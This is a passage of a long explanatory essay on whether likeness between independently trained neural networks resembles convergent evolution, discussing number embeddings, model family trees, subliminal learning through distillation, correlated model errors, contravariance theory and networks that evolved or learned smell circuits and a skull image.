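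The proofs cover only word-embedding methods, and the match with Gemma is an observation. The theory also doesn't fully explain how models represent numbers. Its association measure divides out how common each word is, but Fu and colleagues still found peaks when they kept only how common each number is. The peaks can therefore arise without the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues describe. Their mechanism is a better candidate for explaining the readable remainders, which do depend on words and numbers occurring together. It would produce a strong cycle of 10 if numbers that are 10 apart, such as 20 and 30, occur together unusually often. The two simple methods that Fu and colleagues trained on their own corpus, word2vec and PPMI, had kappas of 29.3% and 27.1% for the last digit, compared with 85.4% for the transformer. Word statistics of this kind therefore account for only some of the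 arrangement.

### Learning from addition alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers of the same size only on addition, starting from random weights. This removes the influence of human writing, apart from the decimal system. They used two tasks and two optimizers, with two seeds for each combination.

In the first task, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into blocks of three. Every run ended with peaks at the expected periods and nearly perfect probes for 2, 5 and 10. In the second task, the numbers and their sums stayed below 1,000, so each was a single token. The results varied from run to run. With Muon, the peaks appeared at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, the model suddenly learned to solve new sums under one seed but never did under the other. The probes remained near chance for all divisors.

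The difference comes from how the model has to write its answer. To add 123,456 and 700,789, it works with two blocks:

1. In the last block, 456 + 789 = 1,245, so it writes 245 and carries 1.
2. In the first block, 123 + 700 + 1 = 824, which gives 824,245.

The last block of the answer is always the remainder after division by 1,000. These remainders wrap around to 0 after 999, so they suit a circular arrangement, as in the networks that learn clock arithmetic. Sums below 1,000 never wrap around, so nothing in that task favours a circular arrangement.

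Length could have been the cause, since nine-digit sums are also harder. To check, Fu and colleagues trained two models on six-digit sums, one with numbers split into blocks of three digits and one with most numbers as single tokens. Only the model with three-digit blocks developed the peaks and readable remainders.

This also changes the interpretation of an earlier result. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on sums of small numbers, found no peaks, and concluded that pretraining on text was crucial. But their numbers were also single tokens, and models can evidently acquire the cycles from addition in blocks as well as from text.

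The periods also change with the number system. On six-digit sums, probes could read the model's remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 when the numbers were written in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes failed.

Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. A digit in base 15 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5, so the model can split the problem into two smaller ones. For example, 11 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. The model can't split the problem this way in base 16, because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and isn't the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor.

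The explanation fits all three bases, but that is a small sample, and the explanation seems hard to reconcile with the argument about blocks. Sums in base 16 also wrap around, and 2 divides every power of 16, so from the block argument alone we would expect a cycle of 2 there. Training on base 9, which also can't be split this way, and on base 12, which can, would be a better test.

### Which result deserves the name?

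Fu and colleagues call both kinds of similarity convergent evolution because both come from shared constraints. The peaks do come from shared constraints, but they are poor evidence that the networks separately arrived at solutions to a common problem. The peaks exist in the text before any network is trained on it, and a transformer reproduces them even when the numbers in its training text are random draws. Similarly, mussels and fish from the same polluted bay may both contain mercury, but we wouldn't call that convergent evolution.

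Readable remainders in models trained on text are a better match for convergent evolution. The raw counts don't provide these remainders, so a network has to build them from other information, and networks of quite different designs do. But the models of Fu and colleagues were all trained on the same text, so it is unclear how independent their solutions are. The work on months also suggests that some of this arrangement again reflects word statistics, though more complex ones than simple counts.

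The model trained on long additions is the strongest case for the analogy. Its training data contained no sentences, yet a linear probe can read from its embeddings whether a number is odd or even and what its last digit is, as it can with text-trained models. The similarity can also be traced to the problem the model was trained to solve. When that problem is changed by using numbers in base 15, the model develops different periods, much as a frog's lens flattens when the adult lives on land.

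The addition models were all transformers of one design, so their agreement is closer to parallel evolution than to convergent evolution. Comparing a model trained on addition with one trained on text is more interesting, but Fu and colleagues compared only their spectra and probe scores, which don't show whether the two models arrange numbers in the same way. One could test this by fitting a rotation from one model's embeddings to the other's on half of the numbers, then checking whether it also aligns the other half.

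## How independent are independently trained models?

Machine-learning researchers usually call two models independently trained if each started from its own random weights. Such models may still share an architecture, tokenizer and optimizer, and may have been trained on many of the same web pages. One may also have been trained on text the other generated.

| What two models may share | Closest counterpart in biology | Where the match is poor |
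|---|---|---|
| Web text | A common environment | Two models can read identical pages, in which people have already sorted the world into categories |
| Tokenizer | An inherited sense organ | Developers can choose a different one for each new model |
| Network design | An inherited body plan | Engineers copy designs from papers and code, without copying any weights |
| Optimizer | An inherited way of producing mutations | An optimizer calculates which changes will help; mutation does not |
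| Another model's outputs as training data | Transfer of genes between species | Outputs are examples of behaviour, not pieces of the network that produced them |
| Trained weights as a starting point | Descent from a common ancestor | The ancestor often stays in use, and developers choose the changes |

A shared design is a little like *Pax6*, a gene that squid and fish both inherited but that doesn't explain their graded lenses. Shared text is harder to classify because it is full of categories people have already made, whereas sunlight contains no plans for an eye. A model that places "dog" near "wolf" may have learned this from people who had already grouped the animals together. Agreement between two language models is then partly agreement among the people who wrote their training text, so the text is more like an inheritance than the table suggests.

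Training two models on different corpora makes them only partly independent. The corpora may contain copies of the same pages, and even if they don't, people wrote most of the text in both. People favor round numbers, for example, and this shared habit is enough to produce the same periodic peaks in different models' number embeddings.

### Family trees of models

Outsiders can't calculate how much training text most pairs of models share, because few developers publish the details. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) looks for signs of relatedness in what the models write, using a method from population genetics that compares populations by how common each variant of a gene is in each. It treats an unfinished line of text as the gene and a model's continuation of that line as the variant.

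They gave each model 128 such lines, taken from mathematics or computer code, and had it continue each line 32 times. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, since different tokenizers split words differently. The similarity of two models is

*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)*P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²),

where *P*₁(*a*|*g*) is the share of the first model's continuations of line *g* that begin with the characters *a*, and the sums run over all lines and continuations. Suppose there is only one line, which one model continues with "like" 80% of the time and "pref" 20% of the time, while another model's figures are 60% and 40%. Their similarity is 0.56/0.59, or about 0.94. A standard algorithm then turns the similarities into a tree.

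For five models descended from Mistral 7B, whose history is public, the method recovered the true tree. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped known families together. However, it mixed the branches of OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which come from different organisations. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were each trained on their own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Models with separate starting weights can look related because they were trained on similar text, so this tree, like the prestin tree for bats, is not a reliable record of descent.

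Records of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) are more direct evidence. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected them for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants, in a tree of five generations. Developers also merge models, so some have two or more parents. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads from the site go to models at least two steps removed from an original. A researcher who treats popular models from the site as independent may therefore be comparing close relatives.

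Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do. They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, since two siblings are separated by two sets of changes, while a parent and child are separated by only one. Developers must be making similar changes to the same starting model, which is close to parallel evolution. The study compared descriptions of the models, such as their licences, languages and tasks, and didn't examine weights or representations.

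In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) ran 7,700 artificial sentences through 43 models from 10 families and measured the distances between the sentences' representations at each layer. They then calculated how much each of 12 grammatical and lexical features, such as the type of relative clause, contributes to those distances. They count two models as similar if the same features matter at corresponding stages of processing.

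Release date was the best predictor of this similarity, followed by model family. Size, depth and the amount of training text mattered less, and the class of design (transformer, state-space model or recurrent network) added little. Design may still matter, because release date stands in for many smaller changes in design as well as changes in training data. But choosing models of different classes is a poor way to make them independent. For example, a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, was much more similar to a layer of Mamba-790M, a state-space model, than to a layer of Qwen3-4B, another transformer. Pythia and Mamba learned from the same corpus, the Pile, which may matter more than their designs.

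### Alike before any training

A shared design can also make networks similar before they have learned anything. Usama and Chang's preprint *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. Untrained versions of the models, whose weights were still random, were more alike than the trained ones.

| | CKA | Neighbour score (*k* = 5) |
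|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Unrelated random vectors with 3,000 coordinates | about 0.79 | about 0.006 |

The last row is calculated rather than measured, and it shows how much of the CKA figure could come from width bias. Unrelated random vectors with *d* coordinates have a CKA of about *d*/(*n* + *d*) on *n* inputs. Models of this size typically have 1,500 to 5,000 coordinates, several times the number of problems used as inputs, so width alone could account for most of the 0.864. Usama and Chang did not calibrate their scores against shuffled inputs, which would have shown whether it does.

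The neighbour score is nearly 100 times its chance level, which width can't explain. A more likely explanation is that an untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so it roughly averages the vectors of all the tokens in a problem. Problems that share many words would then end up close together in any untrained transformer. If so, the similarity is real, but it comes from the design and the inputs.

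Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models diverge, because their similarity scores fall with training. But two trained models could agree less overall and still share something that no untrained model has, such as grouping problems by subject instead of wording. Usama and Chang also cite work by Zeyu Li and colleagues that identifies overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of similar representations.

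They also claim that models agree on their inputs but differ in their reasoning. For each model, they found the layer at which a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions used by the probe changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

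The fall in CKA is weaker evidence than it seems. Raw CKA can also fall because later layers vary along fewer directions, which lowers the score expected by chance. Elsewhere, the preprint reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. All the vectors come from the last token of the problem, before the model has written anything, so they can't capture differences in written step-by-step reasoning.

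Usama and Chang also report that models are more alike on problems that most of them fail (0.897) than on problems that most of them solve (0.830). But the gap varies by subject, from 0.110 for science, 0.084 for common misconceptions and 0.007 for common sense to −0.122 for mathematics, and averages only 0.02 across the four. Models plausibly share more of how they take in text than of how they use it, as do the small networks that add by the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, but this one preprint adds little support for that idea.

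### What one model can pass to another

Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", which is called distillation. Jalouzot and colleagues describe two of the model families they compared, Llama-3.2 and Ministral-3, as distilled. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up traits from its teacher even when the teacher's text has no visible connection to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

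Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

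Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student began as the same model, and largely failed when they didn't. A simple version of their theory explains why. Suppose both begin with weights θ₀, and the teacher's new trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student learns to copy the output by reducing the squared error, its first step is η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number. The part of this step that points along the teacher's change is proportional to

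Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and nothing guarantees that its step will point the same way.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill transferred between models with the same starting point but not to a model from another family. A Qwen teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. Learning from these answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student that began as the same Qwen model from about 27% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

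Qwen and Nemotron differ in more than their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated the factors using small models. The Pythia models in the table below all learned from one corpus, in the same or a different order. The OLMo models learned from the same or different corpora. A student counts as a success if it names the teacher's animal with higher probability than every control student does.

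| What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: corpus only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

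Transfer therefore does not strictly require the teacher and student to start as the same model. But transfer through written numbers is much weaker between different models, and the medians overstate it because they exclude the students that failed. For OLMo, sharing only the corpus gave slightly more transfer than sharing only the starting weights. The advantage of starting as the same model also depends on the training method. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities instead of from written numbers.

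The effect is fragile even within a single model. Nief and colleagues found that it usually disappeared when they changed the student's standard opening instructions between training and testing. It also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on called LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found that it is typically absent when all the weights are trained. However, Tang and colleagues produced it that way in Pythia.

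The results suggest that part of how each model represents information is specific to its training run. In one model, a liking for owls might make the number 087 slightly more likely, only because of how its weights happened to develop. A second model may also represent owls, but with different side effects on numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the weaker transfer between models to model-specific components of the trait's direction in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. This is compatible with the successful transfer of refusal directions, because researchers first fitted a map between the two models in that case, and a list of numbers comes with no such map.

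Stray number lists from one model are unlikely to make a separately trained model much like it, which slightly supports the premise of independence. Ordinary text is a bigger concern, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through prose, even after filtering.

### Shared mistakes

Biologists take shared faults as good evidence of common descent. Humans and other apes have the same broken gene for making vitamin C, and no shared problem would favour breaking it. Shared errors are also useful for comparing models, because two models can agree on a correct answer just because it is correct.

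Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models), compared with 33% for random guessing, and 42% of the time on the other (349 models), compared with 13%. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base design by about 8, so most of the agreement beyond chance remains between models that share neither. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors.

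The most extreme case involved Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Agreement that close suggests a common source, although a mistake in the recorded answers could also produce it.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. However, the human figures come from earlier research, and the correlation depends partly on the questions, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

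Random guessing is also too low a baseline for multiple-choice tests, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would often choose the same ones. The link with accuracy may also arise because strong models fail mostly on questions whose official answer is wrong or unclear. If two good models both give the true answer to a question with a wrong official answer, the leaderboard records a shared error. These results make full independence very unlikely, but they don't show whether the shared errors come from common training text, distillation or the questions themselves.

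### How to secure independence

With enough computing power, researchers can retrain a neural network with one factor changed, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of squid eyes under different conditions. Fu and colleagues kept the network the same and changed the training text, while Tang and colleagues varied the starting weights and the data order separately.

An experiment designed to secure independence could work as follows:

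1. Divide the training text by source, so that no website contributes to both corpora, and remove passages that appear in both. Use text written before chatbots were common, so that neither corpus contains the output of a language model.
2. Give each network its own starting weights, and check that they really differ. Tang and colleagues discovered that some public Pythia models, released as having different starting weights, had not used different seeds for them, and they had to train new ones.
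3. Use a different tokenizer, design and optimizer for each network.
4. Compare the pair with two networks that differ only in their seed, which gives a realistic ceiling, and with untrained networks. Calibrate all the scores.
5. If the similarity disappears, make the networks share one factor at a time until it returns. If it survives, train another pair without its supposed cause, such as a pair that learns sums in base 16 instead of base 10.

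Small models would make this affordable, though the results might not hold for large ones.

How much the networks must differ depends on the claim being tested. To test whether the statistics of human text make models alike, the networks can share those statistics, and only the other factors have to vary. If the claim is that models recover the structure of the world, their training on human text is a rival explanation. Giving the networks different texts, or even texts in different languages, doesn't rule it out, because English and Chinese writers share human senses and interests. At least one network would have to learn from data that people neither wrote nor selected, such as continuous recordings from weather stations or underwater microphones.

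## Do training and natural selection produce likeness for the same reasons?

Two independently trained networks can be alike for different reasons than squid and fish eyes are, so we need to compare what causes the likeness in training and in natural selection.

### Why separate lineages end up alike

Biologists recognise several causes of convergence. Natural selection may favour the same function in both lineages, as it favours low drag in sharks and dolphins. Physics may leave few ways to perform the function, as refraction does for a lens under water. The way embryos develop can also make some variants common and others rare, which is called developmental bias. Adult centipedes, for example, almost always have an odd number of pairs of legs, whether the species has 15 pairs or more than 100. An odd number probably has no advantage, but centipede embryos seem to form most of their segments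 two at a time, so lineages that separately gain legs tend to stay at odd numbers. Some matches are coincidences, like most of the amino acid changes that a microbat shares with a cow.

Likeness is evidence of a common problem only if selection or physics produced it. Biologists disagree about how often they are strong enough to produce the same result again. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a fossil deposit about 508 million years old, and letting it run again. He expected a very different outcome, because he thought luck had largely decided which animals of that time left descendants. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, disagreed. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected a long list of convergent traits and argued that evolution would again produce eyes and probably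 something like human intelligence.

Gould was mostly concerned with which lineages survive and Conway Morris with which traits appear, so they were partly talking about different things. A list of convergent traits can't show how likely those traits were to evolve, because it leaves out useful traits that evolved only once, such as the elephant's trunk.

Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria is closer to a rerun of evolution. In 1988 he founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical cells and gave them all the same glucose solution. All 12 came to grow faster and to have larger cells. The solution also contained citrate, which this species normally can't take up when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to live on it, after more than 30,000 generations. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) then restarted that population from samples frozen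 at different stages. Citrate use evolved again, but only from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change had apparently made it more likely.

This seems to support Conway Morris on growth and Gould on citrate. But in 2016 another laboratory selected directly for citrate use, and it evolved repeatedly within about 100 generations. So the repeatability of an outcome depends on how strongly the conditions select for it, and some researchers have made a similar argument about neural networks.

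### Shared statistics of the data

Huh and colleagues argued mathematically that images and text should lead to the same representation because both record the same events. Suppose there are four kinds of event, and we take 64 pairs of events that occur close together and count how often each combination of kinds appears.

| | Dog | Leash | Boat | Sail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
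| Leash | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Boat | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Sail | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Each kind makes up a quarter of the events, so we would expect 4 in every cell by chance. Dog and leash occur together 1.5 times as often as expected, and dog and boat a quarter as often. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.41 and −1.39.

The argument concerns contrastive networks, which learn to distinguish pairs that really occurred together from pairs put together at random. Their ideal embeddings satisfy

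*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log( *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*)) ) + *c*,

where *c* is the same constant for every pair. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information, and it is the same measure of association that explained the circle of months. If every event has its own image and its own word, the table of counts is the same for images as for words. An ideal image network and an ideal text network would then have the same dot products, apart from the constant, and so the same arrangement.

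This works only if both the images and the text preserve all the information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a writer uses the word "gear" for both leashes and sails. In the text, "dog" and "gear" then occur together 7 times, while chance predicts 8, so their association is −0.13. The images still give 0.41 for dog and leash and −1.39 for dog and sail. The two networks therefore learn different associations, although both have learned their data perfectly.

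The argument also assumes that text and photographs record events at the same rates, which they don't. People seldom write that grass is green, but photographs show it constantly. If the assumptions held, vision and language models would agree on distances as well as categories, but they agree mainly on broad categories. The argument is stronger for two language models, since the text they train on leaves out much the same things.

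To explain the partial agreement, Bangachev and colleagues propose that models share a record of which attributes each object has (a dog is an animal, furry and a pet) but give the attributes different weights. Two good models would then both place dogs near cats, because dogs and cats have many attributes in common, but might differ in how near they place them. If models learn these attributes from data, they should also agree less about rare words, for which they have seen fewer examples. Bangachev and colleagues found this when they compared language models with text-embedding models. The pattern was consistent with an error proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error. This is good evidence that shared data contribute to the likeness, though common words also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being less likely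 to be split by tokenizers.

### Few solutions to hard tasks

Although many kinds of eyespot can distinguish light from dark, few arrangements of tissue can form a sharp image. In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins applied this reasoning to neural networks and called it the contravariance principle. The harder the task, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be.

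Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems. They call two representations weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one into the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale. They prove that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, provided that the task uses that layer's units.

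For example, suppose network A has two units with values (*u*, *v*), while network B's two units have the values (*u* + *v*, *u* − *v*). The two networks are weakly aligned. Both then replace negative values with zero, as many networks do. Consider one input with *u* = −1 and *v* = 1, and another with both at 0. Network A ends up with (0, 1) for the first input and (0, 0) for the second. Network B's values were (0, −2) and (0, 0), so it ends up with (0, 0) for both, and no map can recover the difference between the inputs from those values. If the next layer needs that difference, the networks can stay aligned only if their units match.

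How many units must match depends on the difficulty of the task:

share of matched units ≥ *m* / *d*,

where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number that a network of this design has to use in order to do the task well enough. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 600, at least 60% of them match.

A further theorem assumes only that the networks agree at the last layer. If they contain no redundant units, their earlier layers also align, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

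It is unclear whether real networks meet these demanding conditions. Yamins and Nayebi don't measure *m* for any real task. They argue that it is probably not tiny, because larger models keep improving, but a larger model could improve and still have many redundant units. They also note that training might lead networks to the exceptional weights for which the theorem fails, though they see no reason to expect this.

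Language models that differ only in their random seed are a good test of the theorems because they are trained on the same hard task, predicting text. In transformers, Yamins and Nayebi expect units to match inside the small sub-network of each layer rather than in the vectors that pass between layers. But when Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 medium, little more than 1% of the neurons in those sub-networks matched. Either these models are not minimal or they are not aligned closely enough for the theorems to apply, so the theorems may well be correct and still explain little about language models.

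The broader principle has better support. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025) on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On harder tasks, networks with different seeds had more similar activity over time but less similar weights.

Huh and colleagues proposed a similar cause for networks with different tasks. Each added task rules out some representations, so networks that can do many tasks have fewer representations available. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this by training small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are. The models were given only code numbers for the cities and the answers to the questions, never the cities' coordinates.

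Models trained on a single task arranged the cities quite differently, and the arrangements varied substantially even between seeds of the same task. Models trained on two or three tasks agreed much more, with a CKA of about 0.85 in the deeper layers, even when they had no task in common. The single-task models were accurate too, so accuracy alone doesn't produce agreement, and the variety of tasks seems to be responsible.

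Park's experiment favours convergence, however, because every task depends on the same two coordinates per city and all the models had the same design. The facts behind a photograph and its caption are much less simple. Comparisons with brains also give mixed results. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies to see whether models trained on a wider range of tasks resemble the brain more. In one study, training on many kinds of written instructions raised the resemblance by 6% on average. In another, which took account of model size, such training made no significant difference.

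### A preference for simple solutions

A large network can usually fit its training data with many different sets of weights, and gradient descent reaches some of them much more easily than others. For example, a model might have two weights that only have to satisfy *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2. The squared error has the same slope for both weights, so training always changes them by equal amounts. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, while training that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). Models that start with small weights therefore end up close together, while the final weights of other models depend more on where they started.

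Huh and colleagues suggest that deep networks favour simple solutions, that larger networks do so more strongly, and that this makes their representations more alike. If so, the cause resembles developmental bias in centipedes, because it lies in how the process generates changes. The likeness would then be evidence about gradient descent as much as about the world. A preference for simplicity may also lead networks towards the real structure of the data, if simple explanations are more often true, but agreement between networks doesn't establish this.

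A preference for simplicity also produces agreement only if there is one simplest solution. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines whether there is one for transducers, which are mathematical models of how an environment responds to actions. Two transducers with different hidden states can make exactly the same predictions, and there may be no single smallest version to which all the others reduce. There is one for linear transducers, whose states are vectors that change by linear maps, and for predictive transducers, in which the last state, action and observation fully determine the next state.

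Cifuentes proves that for both of these types, under certain conditions, environments that behave almost alike have almost the same smallest transducer. Two networks trained on slightly different data could therefore still learn almost the same transducer. This supports convergence only if networks contain transducers and reduce them to their smallest form. Researchers have found signs of predictive transducers in transformers, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found linear ones. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on the same short additions and got different results from run to run, so gradient descent doesn't always reach the same solution, even for a simple task.

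### Which differences between the processes matter?

Gradient descent calculates which way to move a single set of weights, while selection acts on a varied population and has no stated objective. Not all of these differences affect convergence.

Whether the process calculates a slope matters less than one might expect. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande showed that selection on traits that vary smoothly changes a population's averages by approximately

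Δ*z* = *G*β

per generation. Here β is the slope of fitness with respect to each trait, and *G* is a table of how much inherited variation each trait has and how far the traits vary together. A step of gradient descent is

Δ*w* = −η∇*L*,

where ∇*L* is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step. Selection and training both make small changes that bring an improvement from the current position, and both can get stuck where no small change helps. The comparison is poorer for small populations, in which a harmful mutation can spread by luck.

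The table *G* has a larger effect on convergence. Suppose that selection favours longer legs and does not act on arm length, so β = (1, 0), and that many of the genes that lengthen legs also lengthen arms. If the rows of *G* are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), the arms lengthen by 0.8 for every unit that the legs do. Two lineages with a similar *G* can therefore end up sharing a trait that selection never favoured. The optimizer has a comparable role in training. When Fu and colleagues replaced Muon with AdamW, the last digits of numbers became harder to read from the same transformer trained on the same text.

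History also constrains lineages more than networks. Every ancestor of the octopus had to survive with the eye it had, whereas a half-trained network can perform badly at every task and continue training. Evolution has to modify existing parts, as when a detoxifying enzyme became a lens protein in squid, but a network that starts from random weights has no parts to modify. We might therefore expect less variety among networks with the same design and data than among animals that face the same problem.

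When two lineages converge, biologists learn something about the problem that both faced. Engineers trained most language models to predict the next token, so they already know the problem that those models share. Likeness between two such models can show only how narrowly that problem, the data and the training method limit the solution.

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* argues that evolution can produce the same result as training without a stated objective. On this account, anything that persists in a changing environment has to predict it, and limited resources favour compact predictions that hold in many conditions. This would explain why brains and networks both represent stable features of their surroundings, but it is less clear why they should also arrange those features in the same way.

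### A smell circuit from gradient descent

Flies and mice are only distantly related, but their circuits for smell are very similar. Their odour receptors come from different gene families, and their embryos build the circuits in different ways. But in both animals, each sensory neuron has one type of receptor, and neurons with the same type send their signals to the same cluster, called a glomerulus. The signals then spread to a much larger group of neurons, each of which gets input from a small and apparently random set of glomeruli.

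In *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained an artificial network to sort invented odours into 100 classes. They based its size on a fly's olfactory system, with 50 receptor types, 500 sensory neurons, 50 relay neurons and a final layer of 2,500 neurons. Each relay neuron stood for the output of one glomerulus. Before training, every neuron was connected to every neuron in the next layer, with random strengths.

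After training on a million odours, the network classified about 75% of new ones correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. Each sensory neuron now had essentially one receptor type. Each relay neuron took its input from about ten sensory neurons, all with the same receptor. Each neuron in the large group received input from three to seven relay neurons, compared with an average of about six in the fly. MIT News (2021) pointed out that this organisation arose in the fly through mutation and selection, and in the network through standard machine learning.

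Wang and colleagues conclude that the circuit reflects the logic of the task rather than shared principles of development. Developmental bias is an unlikely explanation for the network's circuit, since the network did not grow from an embryo. But the task was not the only cause. They also required the connections between these layers to be positive or zero, because the corresponding synapses in the fly are excitatory. Without this constraint, the network was just as accurate but did not form glomeruli.

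The rule may still be part of a genuine common cause. When Wang and colleagues kept it but made relay neurons mix signals from several receptors, accuracy fell substantially. Glomeruli are therefore a good solution for a circuit with excitatory connections, much as a graded sphere is a good lens for an underwater eye. The wiring also depended on the sizes of the layers. With fewer neurons in the final group, the relay neurons began to mix receptors. With more than 50 relay neurons, some took input from one receptor type and others from several.

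Later work at Harvard produced the same circuit using a different objective, efficient coding. Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology describes this as the idea that senses capture as much information as possible within biological limits. The Kempner Institute's *New AI-Based Framework Could Explain Why Evolution Gave So Many Species* reports that the simulated neurons also ended up with one receptor type each and formed glomeruli, under a wide range of conditions. The circuit therefore doesn't depend on the classification task that Wang and colleagues chose.

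### The same skull from two networks

In the odour experiment, gradient descent and natural selection led to similar wiring. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which gradient descent and a different kind of selection produced the same output with very different wiring.

The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network produced each picture by computing a colour from each point's position. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked as parents, and the program made altered copies of the networks that produced them. Nobody set a target, but after many generations one line of networks produced a picture of a skull.

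Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' output pictures look identical. Since the only input is a position, one can also draw each unit's activity as a picture and see how each network builds up the skull.

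In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network has irregular patterns in all 12 layers before the output, where symmetry first appears. Changing its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

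The two networks seem to differ by more than a rotation. When Kumar and colleagues looked along other directions in the representations, or changed many weights together in random directions, the trained network still looked disorganised. The result also counts against a strong preference for simplicity in gradient descent, because a simpler solution existed for the same layers and training did not find it.

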